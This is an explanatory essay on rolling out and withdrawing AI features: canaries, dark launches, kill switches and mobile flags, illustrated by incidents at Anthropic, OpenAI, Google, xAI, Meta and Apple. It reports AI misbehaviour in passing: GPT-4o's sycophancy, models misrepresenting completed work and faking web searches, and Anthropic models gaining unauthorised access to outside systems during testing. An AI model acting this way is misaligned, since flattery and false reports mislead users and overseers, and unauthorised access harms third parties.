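Error rates and response times can look normal while an AI feature is failing. If a summariser invents a clause in a contract, the server still returns a success code, and the invented clause takes no longer to generate than a real one. If a new version starts refusing reasonable requests, response times may even improve, because refusals are short.

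*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives an idea of how common such failures are. They used another AI model to grade a sample of ChatGPT responses. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the grader found fabricated facts in about 322 of every 100,000 responses, misrepresentation of completed work in 259 and lies about tool use in 207. None of these failures would normally raise an error. The sample included only users who let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models, and it left out business accounts.

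A canary for an AI feature needs a way to measure answer quality. A second model can grade a sample, but this costs money and the grader makes mistakes. User ratings are cheaper, but users can rate answers highly because of the fault, as they did with the flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI rolled back in April 2025.

A canary release that measures user satisfaction can miss harm to people who may not be users themselves. For example, strangers' Instagram photographs went into Muse Image pictures, and a canary that compared the satisfaction of people making the pictures could have shown very good results despite the harm to those strangers.

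Google recommends that a canary of a slow process, such as video encoding, last at least as long as one complete job. By the same reasoning, a company would learn little from a 30-minute canary of an AI agent that works on a task for three hours. A canary also can't test code that nobody runs during it, which is how a fault stayed hidden before Google Cloud's outage in June 2025.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

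Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, which reads and edits a user's code and runs commands. In spring 2026 many users complained that it had become worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, published on 23 April, traces the complaints to three changes in the software around the model. The changes also affected two related products, Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, but not Anthropic's API for developers.

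| Change | Active | Who it affected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 who kept the default | Faster but less capable responses |
| Faulty deletion of old reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Users of the same models who returned to a session after more than an hour | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool |
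| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Users of Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 | Lower coding quality |

Anthropic deliberately made "medium" the default reasoning effort, the setting that controls how long the model thinks before it acts. At "high", Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program appeared frozen. In the company's tests, "medium" was slightly less capable but much faster on most tasks. Anthropic explained its reasons for the change in a message inside the product.

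Users soon reported that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people stayed on medium. After more complaints, the company restored the higher default. A canary release of the medium default would have looked successful if engineers had measured only response times.

Anthropic designed the deletion of old reasoning to save money. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so that the model can refer back to its reasons for each edit. Anthropic also caches recently processed text, which makes the next request cheaper, but the text drops out of the cache after a period of inactivity. When a user came back after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete the old reasoning once, so that the servers had less text to reprocess.

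A bug kept deleting the model's reasoning at every turn for the rest of the session, so the model worked with less and less record of why it had done things. The deletions also kept later requests from using the cache, which Anthropic thinks is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected.

The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and Anthropic's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, so no session that began during a 30-minute canary could have shown it. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce, and one of them, a change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

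Opus 4.7 tends to be wordy, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt limiting text between tool calls to 25 words and final responses to 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic saw no loss of quality in several weeks of internal testing and released the change with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

While investigating the complaints, Anthropic ran a broader set of tests, removing lines from the system prompt to measure the effect of each. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company removed the instruction in its 20 April release.

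A loss of that size is detectable in principle. Suppose Claude Code normally completes 70% of tasks correctly and a new prompt reduces this to 67%. With a 5% risk of a false alarm, a company would need about 3,800 scored tasks in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop. A popular product could collect that many tasks quickly. Scoring them is harder, because a server can count crashes automatically but can't easily check whether a user's code is right.

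The timing of the changes made the complaints confusing. From 26 March to 7 April, some users had both lower reasoning effort and the deletion bug, while others had one or neither. From 10 to 16 April, none of the three changes was active. Anthropic began investigating in early March, but at first it couldn't easily distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its staff's own use reproduced the problems.

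Outside accounts agree on the causes but differ on how long the episode lasted. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) puts it at six weeks. Willison's commentary *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026), which has the same title as Anthropic's post, refers to two months of complaints and concludes that the models were not to blame. By Anthropic's dates, just under seven weeks passed between the first change and the last fix.

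Google strongly advises running only one canary at a time, because overlapping changes can distort each other's results. It also warns against using before-and-after comparisons instead of comparing two groups at the same time, because users' behaviour varies from day to day. A control group that kept the old settings would have given Anthropic a steadier comparison than the previous month's complaints.

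Anthropic promised several changes:

- More of its staff will use exactly the same version of Claude Code as the public.
- Every change to the system prompt will go through a broad set of tests on each model, and changes meant for one model will apply only to that model.
- Any change that might make the product less capable will have a soak period, more extensive tests and a gradual rollout.

A soak period is a fixed wait at one stage that gives slow faults time to appear. The promise suggests that Anthropic hadn't used gradual rollouts for at least some of these changes. Soak periods should help with faults like the deletion bug if enough users return to idle sessions during the wait. The broader tests will probably help more with the system prompt, because waiting longer reveals little if the company is measuring the wrong things.

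### Dark launches and actions in the outside world

A dark launch avoids exposing users to bad answers. *Dark Launching* gives the example of an online shop that wants to suggest extra products at checkout. The shop runs its new recommendation engine for real customers but doesn't display the suggestions. If the engine slows the checkout down, an operator turns it off with a feature flag without customers ever knowing it was there.

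Facebook has done this with new versions of its News Feed and search. In the talk published by LaunchDarkly, the Facebook engineer describes copying live requests to a separate set of machines, comparing the new results with the old ones and discarding the new ones. The engineer says this "costs a lot of money" because Facebook has to process the same requests twice.

In a dark launch of the summariser, the company would send the model each document a user opens and discard the summary. It would learn how long summaries take, what they cost and how often the safety filters block them. It could also have a second model check a sample for invented facts. But it wouldn't learn whether people find the summaries useful or what they would ask next, because no user would see a summary.

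A dark launch also hides only the output: the model still processes every document, which some users may object to.

Sending copied traffic to new code is risky when that code can change other systems. Google warns that artificial test traffic sent to a billing system could cause card companies to charge real customers. Copied traffic could do the same. A shared cache can also distort the results. If the old version has already fetched a piece of data, the new version can read it from the cache and seem faster than it is.

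An AI agent with tools can have many side effects. Suppose a user asks an assistant to move a meeting and tell the other guests. If a hidden copy of a new version handles the same request with working tools, the guests may get two emails with different times. The company can block the copy's tools, but then the test ends at the first tool call, because what the model does next depends on what the tool returns.

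Even deliberate tests can pose a serious danger. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during tests that were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding.

At OpenAI, Williams and colleagues tested replaying old conversations, a safer alternative to copying live ones. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next response. They counted various kinds of bad behaviour in these responses and, after the new model's release, compared the counts with what happened in practice. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations across four releases.

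When the rate of a type of forbidden content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts. Exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the replays were no more accurate on average than assuming that each rate would match the previous model's.

The replays' largest error was in predicting how often GPT-5.4 would use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. They predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 responses, but the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the error to differences between the replay system and the real product, including a difference in how responses were generated, which they have since corrected.

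For programming agents, another model wrote the result that each tool would probably have returned. This simulator had the original conversation, a copy of the user's code from the same date, examples of past tool results and read-only access to some network services. A judge model then tried to distinguish simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked the extra material, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all of it, which is about the rate expected from guessing.

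This makes replay a promising way to test agents, but the results come from OpenAI employees' programming work and may not apply to assistants that send emails or book flights. Even a convincing simulation can't show how a real recipient would respond to a wrong email. Read-only access also isn't entirely safe, because a search request can contain private information.

Like a small canary release, replay can miss rare harms. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling. They also warn that old conversations may never trigger a failure that depends on a new ability, such as using a tool the earlier model didn't have.

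A company eventually has to let some people use a new tool to test it under real conditions. In a canary release, the company limits the potential damage by starting with a few users. It can also ask them to approve each action before it runs, but they may approve a harmful one, so the company needs to be able to withdraw the tool quickly.

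## How long a server-side withdrawal takes

A company can switch off a server-side function within minutes if four conditions hold:

- Every use of the function passes through the company's machines.
- Engineers built the switch and its fallback before the problem arose.
- The machines receive the new setting quickly.
- Someone has noticed the problem and decided to act.

An engineer in Meta Tech Podcast's *Configurations* (2026) says Meta now regularly meets its five-second target for delivering a setting to all its servers, though the company commits only to one or two minutes. Its usual canary tests add 20 to 25 minutes, and some services use a gradual rollout that takes a couple of hours on average.

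A claim that a switch works "in minutes" depends heavily on when timing starts, because noticing the problem and deciding what to do about it can take days.

### Five stages of a withdrawal

The total time is the sum of five stages:

total time = detection + diagnosis + decision + propagation + recovery

| Stage | Ends when |
|---|---|
| Detection | A person or a monitor notices the problem |
| Diagnosis | Engineers know enough to choose a remedy |
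| Decision | Someone with the authority to do so orders it |
| Propagation | Every machine obeys the new setting |
| Recovery | Users have normal service again, apart from the withdrawn function |

In practice the stages can overlap, because engineers can prepare a switch while they are still looking for the cause.

Suppose the document summariser handles 10 million documents a day, and one summary in 100,000 is dangerously wrong. Users then get 100 dangerous summaries a day. Noticing the fault a day earlier would prevent 100 dangerous summaries, while cutting propagation time from one minute to five seconds would prevent about 0.06.

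Problems in AI services seem to be harder to detect than those in other software. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) compared Microsoft's AI incidents with those in its other cloud services from June 2020 to February 2024. People, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3% of the AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of the others. The AI incidents also took about 1.7 times as long on average to bring under control. Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, which probably explains part of the gap. But monitors also have trouble recognising bad answers, and users often reported those.

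False alarms may also slow the decision, because an operator who has seen many of them has some reason to wait before turning off a popular feature. In the same data, 11.0% of the incidents that monitors raised for AI services were false alarms, compared with 3.8% elsewhere.

*Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) examined 156 serious incidents in Microsoft's language-model services from April to June 2025. Automatic checks caught about 74% of them before customers reported anything. A quarter of April's incidents still took more than about 32 hours to mitigate after they began, and a quarter of May's took more than about 49 hours.

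These times don't measure how long a switch takes. Microsoft handles some of these incidents only in business hours, and in nearly half of all cases engineers did nothing but watch the service. Most of the incidents were server errors, not harmful answers. Ranganathan and colleagues attribute the long times partly to hotfixes, changes to code or configuration that engineers have to make and check during the incident. Rerouting traffic and restarting machines were faster but were the main remedy in only about 13% of cases.

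Diagnosis is hard in a large company because so much changes at once. According to the Meta Tech Podcast, Meta's engineers narrow the search by comparing when each change was tested with when errors spiked, which usually leaves a handful of possible causes.

Operators can often act before they finish diagnosing a problem. In *Generic mitigations*, Mace (2020) recommends preparing a few remedies that work on many kinds of outage, such as returning to an older version, moving traffic elsewhere or blocking one user. Operators still need some understanding of the problem, because if a faulty release is spreading from region to region, moving traffic to the next region may gain only 30 minutes. A kill switch for an AI function suits this approach well, because the operator needs to know which function is causing harm but not why.

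Google uses AI to shorten the early stages. *AI in SRE* (Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues) describes Detectr, a system that groups complaints from social media, support requests and forums to find outages that ordinary monitors miss. Another tool spends about two minutes collecting evidence on each alert before an engineer sees it. A system like Detectr could also help find bad AI answers if users complain about them.

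### Google Cloud on 12 June 2025

Google Cloud's outage of June 2025 shows how the stages add up when engineers notice a fault almost at once. The failure was in Service Control, a program that checks whether each request to Google's services is authorised and within the customer's quota. At about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, copies of Service Control began crashing around the world, and requests failed. Google's own incident report, which a customer reproduced in full in Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025), gives these times:

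| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Within 2 minutes | Engineers were assessing the incident |
| Within 10 minutes | They had identified the cause and were preparing a "red button" to disable the faulty code |
| About 25 minutes | The red button was ready to roll out |
| Within 40 minutes | The rollout was complete, and smaller regions began to recover |
| About 1 hour | Google posted its first public notice |
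| Up to about 2 hours 40 minutes | Service Control recovered in us-central-1, one of the larger regions |

Detection and diagnosis together took no more than 10 minutes. Engineers then spent about 15 minutes getting the button ready and up to 15 more rolling it out. If Google measured us-central-1's recovery time from the start of the outage, as it did the other times, the region needed about two hours after the rollout to recover fully.

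Recovery was slow because many copies of Service Control restarted at once and overloaded the database they all had to read. Programs can avoid such a rush by waiting a random time before each retry, and longer after each failure, but Service Control didn't do this. Google had to slow the restarts and send some of the database traffic elsewhere.

The outage lasted longer for customers than the time for the button suggests. Ventrata, whose online checkout depended on Google Cloud, opened an incident notice 42 minutes after the crashes began, and reported that its services had mostly recovered nearly two hours later. Google's public notice was late because the outage had also taken down its status page. Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025) lists the whole event at 7 hours 27 minutes, because some products took longer to recover than Service Control.

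### Why Google had a red button but no feature flag

Google had released the faulty code region by region from 29 May without problems, because the code ran only when Service Control read a certain kind of quota policy, and no such policy existed during the rollout. On 12 June someone added one with blank fields. Google's systems copied it to every region within seconds, so the new code ran everywhere at almost the same time. The code couldn't handle the blanks and crashed. Each time Service Control restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

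The staged rollout therefore limited the spread of the code but not of the data that triggered it. *Quick takes on the GCP public incident write-up* (Hochstein, 2025) compares this to laying a land mine in each region and seeing none go off. Google could have found the fault by adding a test policy in the first region, or by sending the real policy to one region at a time. It has promised to spread such data gradually in future.

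The code had a red button but no feature flag, although a flag can also turn code off. This puzzled Hochstein, because in his experience companies build such buttons on top of flags. Google didn't explain the choice, but its terms suggest that the two have different purposes. It describes flags as a way to turn a feature on gradually, by region and customer project, starting with its own projects. *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering* defines a "Big Red Button" as a simple action that reverses or shuts down whatever is causing trouble. The definition is broad enough to include unplugging a desktop computer, which one engineer did to stop a dangerous change before it could spread.

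The button let Google turn the quota code off, but not turn it on gradually. Google believes that a flag would have exposed the fault in staging, its test environment. Hochstein fairly asks how Google can know this, since staging would also have needed a policy that ran the new code. Even if staging had missed the fault, a flag turned on in only one region would have confined the crashes to that region. Google now plans to put all changes to critical programs behind flags that are off by default.

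Google also doesn't say why the button took 15 minutes to prepare. Mace wants "panic buttons" that any on-call engineer feels comfortable using at the slightest suspicion that they might help, and argues that engineers have to practise with them. As an example of what can happen otherwise, Walcer and colleagues describe a 15-minute YouTube outage in 2016, when engineers tried a risky method of reducing server load and set off a chain of further failures.

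### OpenAI's rollback of GPT-4o

An AI model can behave badly for days without crashing. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives most of the timeline, and Fortune reported the last step from posts by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive:

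| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began rolling out the update |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout was complete |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concluded that the behaviour was unacceptable and changed the system prompt late that night |
| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback to the previous version |
| Tuesday 29 April | Free users were back on the previous version, and Altman hoped paid users would follow later that day |

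The first remedy came about three days after the rollout began. The rollback then took around 24 hours. Even if it had taken five minutes, users would still have had the sycophantic model for most of the episode.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, and others worried about its tone and style. But its standard test results looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests OpenAI used to approve launches measured sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems. OpenAI launched the model because of the users' positive response, and later called this "the wrong call".

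The trial was a weak check for this fault because it relied partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had added the same kind of ratings as a reward in training, and it believes this probably made the model more agreeable. A model trained to earn thumbs-up ratings was likely to do well in a trial that counted them.

OpenAI has since said it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgment and the measurements look good. This policy should shorten the decision stage, because staff won't have to wait for measurements to confirm what testers have noticed. It will also delay some harmless updates.

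OpenAI says the rollback took a day because it wanted to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. It gives no technical details, but the hardware probably explains much of the delay. A large model occupies many specialised processors, and a machine running the new version has to load the old one before it can switch back. If the company moved 4% of its traffic an hour to keep enough machines available, the whole change would take 25 hours.

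### Grok in July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok can reply publicly to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it posted antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler, in some cases without users asking for anything of the kind. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of the cause. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, an update to the software around the model had added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. They told it, among other things, not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct" and to match the tone of the post it was answering.

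xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July and paused Grok's replies on X about 16 hours after the update, at around 3 p.m. If staff noticed at any time before noon, at least three hours passed before the pause. xAI used that time at least partly to investigate. It ran experiments with different instructions removed until it found the ones responsible.

Staff needed those experiments to make the repair, but not to pause Grok's public replies. They could see that the replies were the problem and could stop them without knowing which sentence in the prompt had caused them. Pausing earlier would have meant losing a popular feature for a few more hours, which seems a small sacrifice to prevent those posts.

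People disagreed about the cause of the fault. xAI said it was the added instructions and not the model, in which case deleting them was enough. An expert quoted in Value the Markets' *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* thought a real fix would probably require retraining, and called filters and prompt edits "Band-Aids". Elon Musk, who runs xAI, seemed to agree in part a few days later. Maginative (2025) quotes a post in which he described spending several hours on the system prompt, only to find "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". Both accounts could be true if the old instructions triggered the worst posts and the model had a weaker tendency to produce similar ones.

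### Flags, prompts, filters and models compared

These cases allow a comparison of the main remedies, though companies have published few exact times. The table assumes that the provider stores its prompts and filter thresholds as remote configuration, so changes to them propagate as quickly as changes to flags.

| Remedy | Time to take effect | What can delay it | How complete it is |
|---|---|---|---|
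| Feature flag | Seconds to minutes | A missing or untested fallback | Stops the function for everyone the rule covers |
| System prompt | Seconds to minutes | Writing the new text and testing it for side effects | Partial, because the model may not follow it |
| Safety filter | Seconds to minutes for a new threshold | Building a filter for a new kind of harm | Blocks only what the filter recognises |
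| Served model | About a day for GPT-4o | Loading the old version and moving traffic to it | Removes everything that came with the new version |

OpenAI edited the prompt on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm, and then removed the cause with a slower rollback of the model. This order is sensible, but a hurried edit can cause new problems. Even after several weeks of testing, Anthropic missed that a short instruction for Claude Code lowered coding quality.

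A filter wouldn't have helped much with GPT-4o, because flattery isn't a forbidden subject and the line between encouragement and sycophancy depends on the person and the question. Filters work better when the unwanted content is easy to define, but even then engineers may need to write new code. Chen and colleagues describe a weakness that let people hide text that an AI model could read but humans couldn't see. Microsoft's engineers wrote code to delete the invisible characters from users' requests and put it behind a feature flag. Code fixes ended only 7.6% of the serious AI incidents in the study, partly because writing and releasing code is slow, while rollbacks of code or configuration ended 15.2%.

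A provider can change models much faster if it keeps the old version running with enough spare machines, because the operator then only has to change a setting that directs traffic. But keeping a full second set of machines for a model used by hundreds of millions of people would be extremely expensive. Ranganathan and colleagues found that the supply of spare processors also limited how quickly Microsoft could move work away from faulty machines. A cheaper compromise is to keep the old version running for the new one's first few days, when a rollback is most likely. For example, GPT-4o's sycophancy became clear to OpenAI within three days.

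### What continues after the switch flips

A flag affects only the requests that reach a check after the new value arrives. Work that has already passed the check usually continues.

In a chat, this often matters little. A reply already in progress may finish, but the new setting applies to the user's next message. But the earlier replies stay in the conversation, and the model processes them again with each new message. After OpenAI's rollback, the older version of GPT-4o may therefore have continued some conversations in the newer version's flattering tone.

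Some programs read their settings only when they start, so they can keep an old value until someone restarts them, even if the new value reached the machine within seconds. Some of Meta's services work this way, and Meta forces them to restart during gradual rollouts so that they pick up the change. Its engineers regard settings of this kind as among the riskiest, because a test can finish before the program has read the new value. If a kill switch depends on such a setting, the control panel may show the feature as off while it is still running.

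Queued jobs can continue for longer. Suppose a company has asked the summariser to process 60,000 old documents overnight, at 1,000 a minute. If the program checks the flag only when it accepts the job, it will keep producing summaries for up to an hour after the switch. If it checks again before each document, it will stop within seconds of receiving the new value. The company must then discard the remaining documents, give them the plain headings, or hold them. Held jobs can cause a rush when the function returns, like the one that slowed Google's recovery, so operators should release them gradually.

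Checking the flag immediately before the call to the model stops new summaries, but the editor may have cached old ones to avoid paying for them twice. If it keeps them for 24 hours, readers could see a withdrawn summary for up to a day. Developers can prevent this by checking the flag before the editor displays any summary, cached or new. Operators can also delete the cached summaries, though copies in emails and exported files will remain.

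Agents are the hardest case because they take actions throughout a task. Suppose an agent's tasks take three hours and the software checks the flag only at the start. An agent that began just before the feature was switched off will work for almost three more hours. If tasks start at a steady rate, the agents running at that moment will continue for 90 minutes on average. If the software checks the flag before every tool call, each agent will stop after its current step.

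But stopping at the next step can leave a task half done. An agent that is changing a traveller's flight may have cancelled the old booking and not yet made the new one. The company should stop the agent immediately if it is sending money to strangers, but if its only fault is badly written emails, it may be better to let it finish the booking and accept no new tasks. Developers have to decide in advance which steps belong together, since the operator won't have time to study each unfinished task.

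Several of Google's rules for agents that work on its own servers would help with a withdrawal. Papapanagiotou and colleagues require that operators be able to interrupt any action an agent takes. Agents have separate identities from their developers and get access only when they need it, so an operator can refuse an agent's next request for access without locking out the engineers who have to clean up. Google also records each action, which shows the engineers where the agent stopped.

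Switching off an AI feature can't undo some of its effects. After pausing Grok, xAI still had to delete posts that users had already read and could have copied. A company that stops an email agent can't recall the messages it has sent, and may have to write to the recipients itself.

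## Why features on phones and computers are harder to withdraw

A server-side switch works quickly because every request passes through machines the company controls. A feature that runs on a phone or laptop may never contact those machines, so the instruction to turn it off first has to reach the device. How long this takes depends on where the model runs and whether the app checks a remotely controlled flag before using the model.

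### Three ways to build the same feature

Suppose the company behind the document summariser releases a phone app. It could build the app in three ways:

| Where the model runs | How the company withdraws the summaries | When a phone stops producing them |
|---|---|---|
| On the company's servers | It changes a setting on the servers | At the next request |
| On the phone, behind a flag that the company controls remotely | It changes the flag | Once the app has fetched the new value and read it |
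| On the phone, with no such flag | It releases a software update | Once the phone has installed the update |

Only an on-device model without a remote flag needs a software update.

When the app calls a server, the company can refuse requests from every copy of the app, however old. But an old copy may handle the refusal badly, perhaps by showing a blank panel, and the company can't repair a copy that its owner never updates. It would be safer for the server to send the document's headings where the app expects a summary, because even a three-year-old copy could display them.

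A remote flag can suspend an on-device model without removing it from the phone, because the app doesn't run the model while the flag is off. But the phone has to be switched on and connected before the app can receive the change.

If the app has no flag, the company can't add one remotely, because the installed copy has no code to read it. Users may have a setting to turn the summaries off, but the company can only ask them to use it.

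### How Meta's phone apps get their settings

Meta's MobileConfig system manages the settings of Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and its other apps on billions of devices. The company's largest Android app has more than 26,000 settings. Meta pushes new settings to its servers within seconds, but its phone apps normally request theirs. Guo and colleagues explain that an app often isn't running when a setting changes, that push notifications to phones are less reliable than messages between servers, and that constant pushes to billions of phones would cost too much.

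An app that uses MobileConfig gets its settings as follows:

1. When a user logs in for the first time after installing the app, the app waits while it fetches the current settings. If the fetch fails or takes too long, the app starts with default values that developers compiled into it.

2. The app saves the settings on the phone. The next time it starts, it uses this saved copy immediately and fetches new values in the background.

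3. Whenever the user returns to the app, it checks whether four hours have passed since the last fetch. If so, it fetches again.

4. When new values arrive, the app uses them for any settings it hasn't read yet. A setting it has already read keeps its old value for the rest of the session, which lasts until the app restarts from scratch or the user logs out.

As on a server, the default applies only when no value is saved, so it matters mainly for new installations and for settings that an app update has just added.

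Holding values for a session prevents odd changes on the screen, such as a button turning from blue to green while someone is using it, but it can also delay a kill switch. Someone who uses the summariser in the morning and then switches to another app may not end the session, because phones can keep an app paused in the background for hours or days. The app may fetch the new value that afternoon and keep using the old one.

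Guo and colleagues compare this design with Firebase Remote Config, a Google service that other companies use for their apps' settings. Firebase offers three ways to load new settings. An app can wait for them each time it starts, which would add about 2.5 seconds to the startup of Meta's largest app. It can start with saved settings and switch to the new ones as soon as they arrive, or it can save the new ones for the next start. Meta rejected the immediate switch because it can cause visible changes. The immediate switch seems the best of the three for a kill switch, though, since the company wants the feature to disappear.

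### Meta's experiment with emergency pushes

In 2016 a Meta developer accidentally changed the maximum number of comments that an app would fetch from 25 to 0, so users saw no comments. Meta corrected the value on its servers quickly, but then had to wait more than a day for most phones to restart the app and apply the correction.

The incident led Meta to speed up its work on an emergency push. A developer chooses which phones to notify, for example by model, country or app version. Meta's servers send those phones a number that goes up with each emergency. If the number is higher than the one saved on the phone, the app fetches the corrected value and an instruction about when to apply it. The app can wait for its next restart, use the new value the next time it reads the setting, restart when the user switches away from the app, or restart immediately.

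Guo and colleagues tested how quickly a changed setting took effect in production. They measured the percentage of reads that returned the new value, using a moving 30-minute window. A read is one occasion on which an app looks up the setting. The last two columns below apply their results to a withdrawn feature whose flag gets a steady 10 million reads an hour:

| Method | New value after 4 hours | New value after 24 hours | Old reads per hour at 4 hours | Old reads per hour at 24 hours |
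|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fetching | 26% | 85% | 7.4 million | 1.5 million |
| Emergency push, no restart | 40% | 92% | 6 million | 0.8 million |
| Emergency push, forced restart | Nearly 100% (inferred) | Nearly 100% (inferred) | Close to zero | Close to zero |

With ordinary fetching, users would still be getting the withdrawn feature 7.4 million times an hour after four hours, and 1.5 million times an hour after a day. Both rates are close to what they would be if the share of reads returning the old value halved every nine hours. If it halved steadily at that pace, about 110 million of the first day's 240 million reads would return the old value. Meta's usual canary tests can delay a change by up to another four and a half hours.

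The push alone helps little, because most of the delay comes from waiting for the app to restart. Meta therefore forces a restart in almost all real emergencies, which happen about once a quarter. The engineers inferred the result for forced restarts because they didn't want to interrupt real users for an experiment. On their own phones, the app restarted with the new value within seconds. Their figure leaves out the brief period when a newly opened app uses the old value before restarting. It also doesn't apply to phones with no connection, which can't receive the push.

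The results are shares of reads, not of users. Adhikari, Bao and colleagues (2023), in *Mobile Configuration at Meta*, describe the same 26% and 40% as shares of users, but probably loosely. Someone who restarts the app ten times a day contributes many reads and gets the new value early, while someone who doesn't open it contributes none, so the share of users with the new value was probably lower. Adhikari and colleagues also write that phones may take up to 24 hours to pick up a change, which is a little optimistic because 15% of reads still returned the old value after 24 hours.

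### Why 99.7% of settings can still be up to date

Guo and colleagues report that, for settings overall, the median share of reads that returned the current value was 99.7% for Meta's largest app on Android and 99.84% on iPhones. These figures are much higher than the 26% after four hours, but they measure something different.

The overall figure includes every setting, and most settings don't change on a given day. A saved copy of an unchanged setting is correct even if it is a week old. Suppose 1% of reads involve a setting that changed recently, and 30% of those reads return the old value. Then only 0.3% of all reads are wrong, and the overall figure is 99.7%.

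The experiment also used an unfavourable setting, one that the app reads immediately after it starts. New values take a couple of seconds to arrive, so the app had already read the old value and had to keep it for the session. Without a forced restart, the new value took effect only the next time the app started after fetching it. Most settings belong to features that people reach later, by which time the fetch has usually finished.

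A kill switch someone has just used is a recently changed setting, so the 99.7% is a poor guide to how quickly it will work. But developers can avoid the experiment's worst delays by having the app read the flag when a user taps "Summarise" rather than at startup. The app would then usually have the latest value for the first summary of a session. For people who have already used the feature, an emergency push can make the app use the new value at its next read, so their next tap would show the headings without a restart.

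### Old versions of an app

A remote flag works only in versions of the app that contain it. Guo and colleagues give the age of the versions installed on users' phones for Meta's largest Android app:

| Age of the installed version | Share of installations older than this |
|---|---|
| 49 days | 99% |
| 56 days | 86% |
| 63 days | 66% |
| 70 days | 44% |
| 77 days | 27% |
| 217 days | 10% |
| 504 days | 5% |
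| 987 days | 1% |

The oldest version still in use was 2,499 days old, or almost seven years. For an app with a billion installations, the 1% older than 987 days would be 10 million copies.

These ages roughly show how long a withdrawal takes if the company has to update the app. Suppose every installed version contains the summariser and the company releases a version without it. If users update at the pace the table implies, 27% of installations will still have the summariser after 77 days and 10% after 217 days. These percentages would be lower for a new feature, because people who rarely update their apps are also slow to get the feature.

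Old versions also make it riskier to delete a flag after a launch. A team can restore a deleted flag on a server by deploying it again, but on phones, some copies of the version without the flag may stay in use for years.

In MobileConfig, when the server marks a setting as having no value, the app uses its compiled default. If a team withdraws a feature and later deletes the flag's rules to tidy up, the feature could return in old versions of the app whose default is ON.

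### Apple's summaries of news alerts

Apple withdrew an AI feature through a software update in January 2025. The feature, part of Apple Intelligence, combined several notifications into a short summary. It was available on all iPhone 16 models, the iPhone 15 Pro and Pro Max, and some iPads and Macs. Willison (2024) understood that an Apple model with 3 billion parameters wrote the summaries on the device.

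On 21 November 2024, a summary of New York Times alerts included the words "Netanyahu arrested". The newspaper had reported only that the International Criminal Court had issued a warrant for the Israeli prime minister's arrest. In December, in the week Apple Intelligence launched in the UK, a summary of BBC alerts falsely said that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering an American insurance executive, had shot himself. The summary appeared under the BBC's name, and the broadcaster complained to Apple. Willison was writing about the error by 14 December.

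Apple didn't respond to the complaint until January, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. The company then promised an update to make clearer which text came from AI. Critics thought this inadequate because labelling false headlines wouldn't correct them.

Apple changed course on 16 January 2025, saying that summaries for news and entertainment apps would be temporarily unavailable in the latest test version of iOS 18.3, its next iPhone system (Axios, *Apple pauses AI-generated news alerts after headline notification errors*, 2025). The public version came out on 27 January (MacRumors, *Apple Releases iOS 18.3 With Visual Intelligence and Notification Summary Improvements*, 2025), so people who weren't using the test version had to wait another 11 days or turn the summaries off themselves. Anyone who put off installing iOS 18.3 presumably waited longer.

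The summaries look like an on-device feature without a remote flag, but Apple hasn't said whether it could have turned them off remotely. It may have preferred an update because it was also putting all remaining summaries in italics, which probably needed new code. If it had a flag, it could have stopped the news summaries on 16 January and added the italics later.

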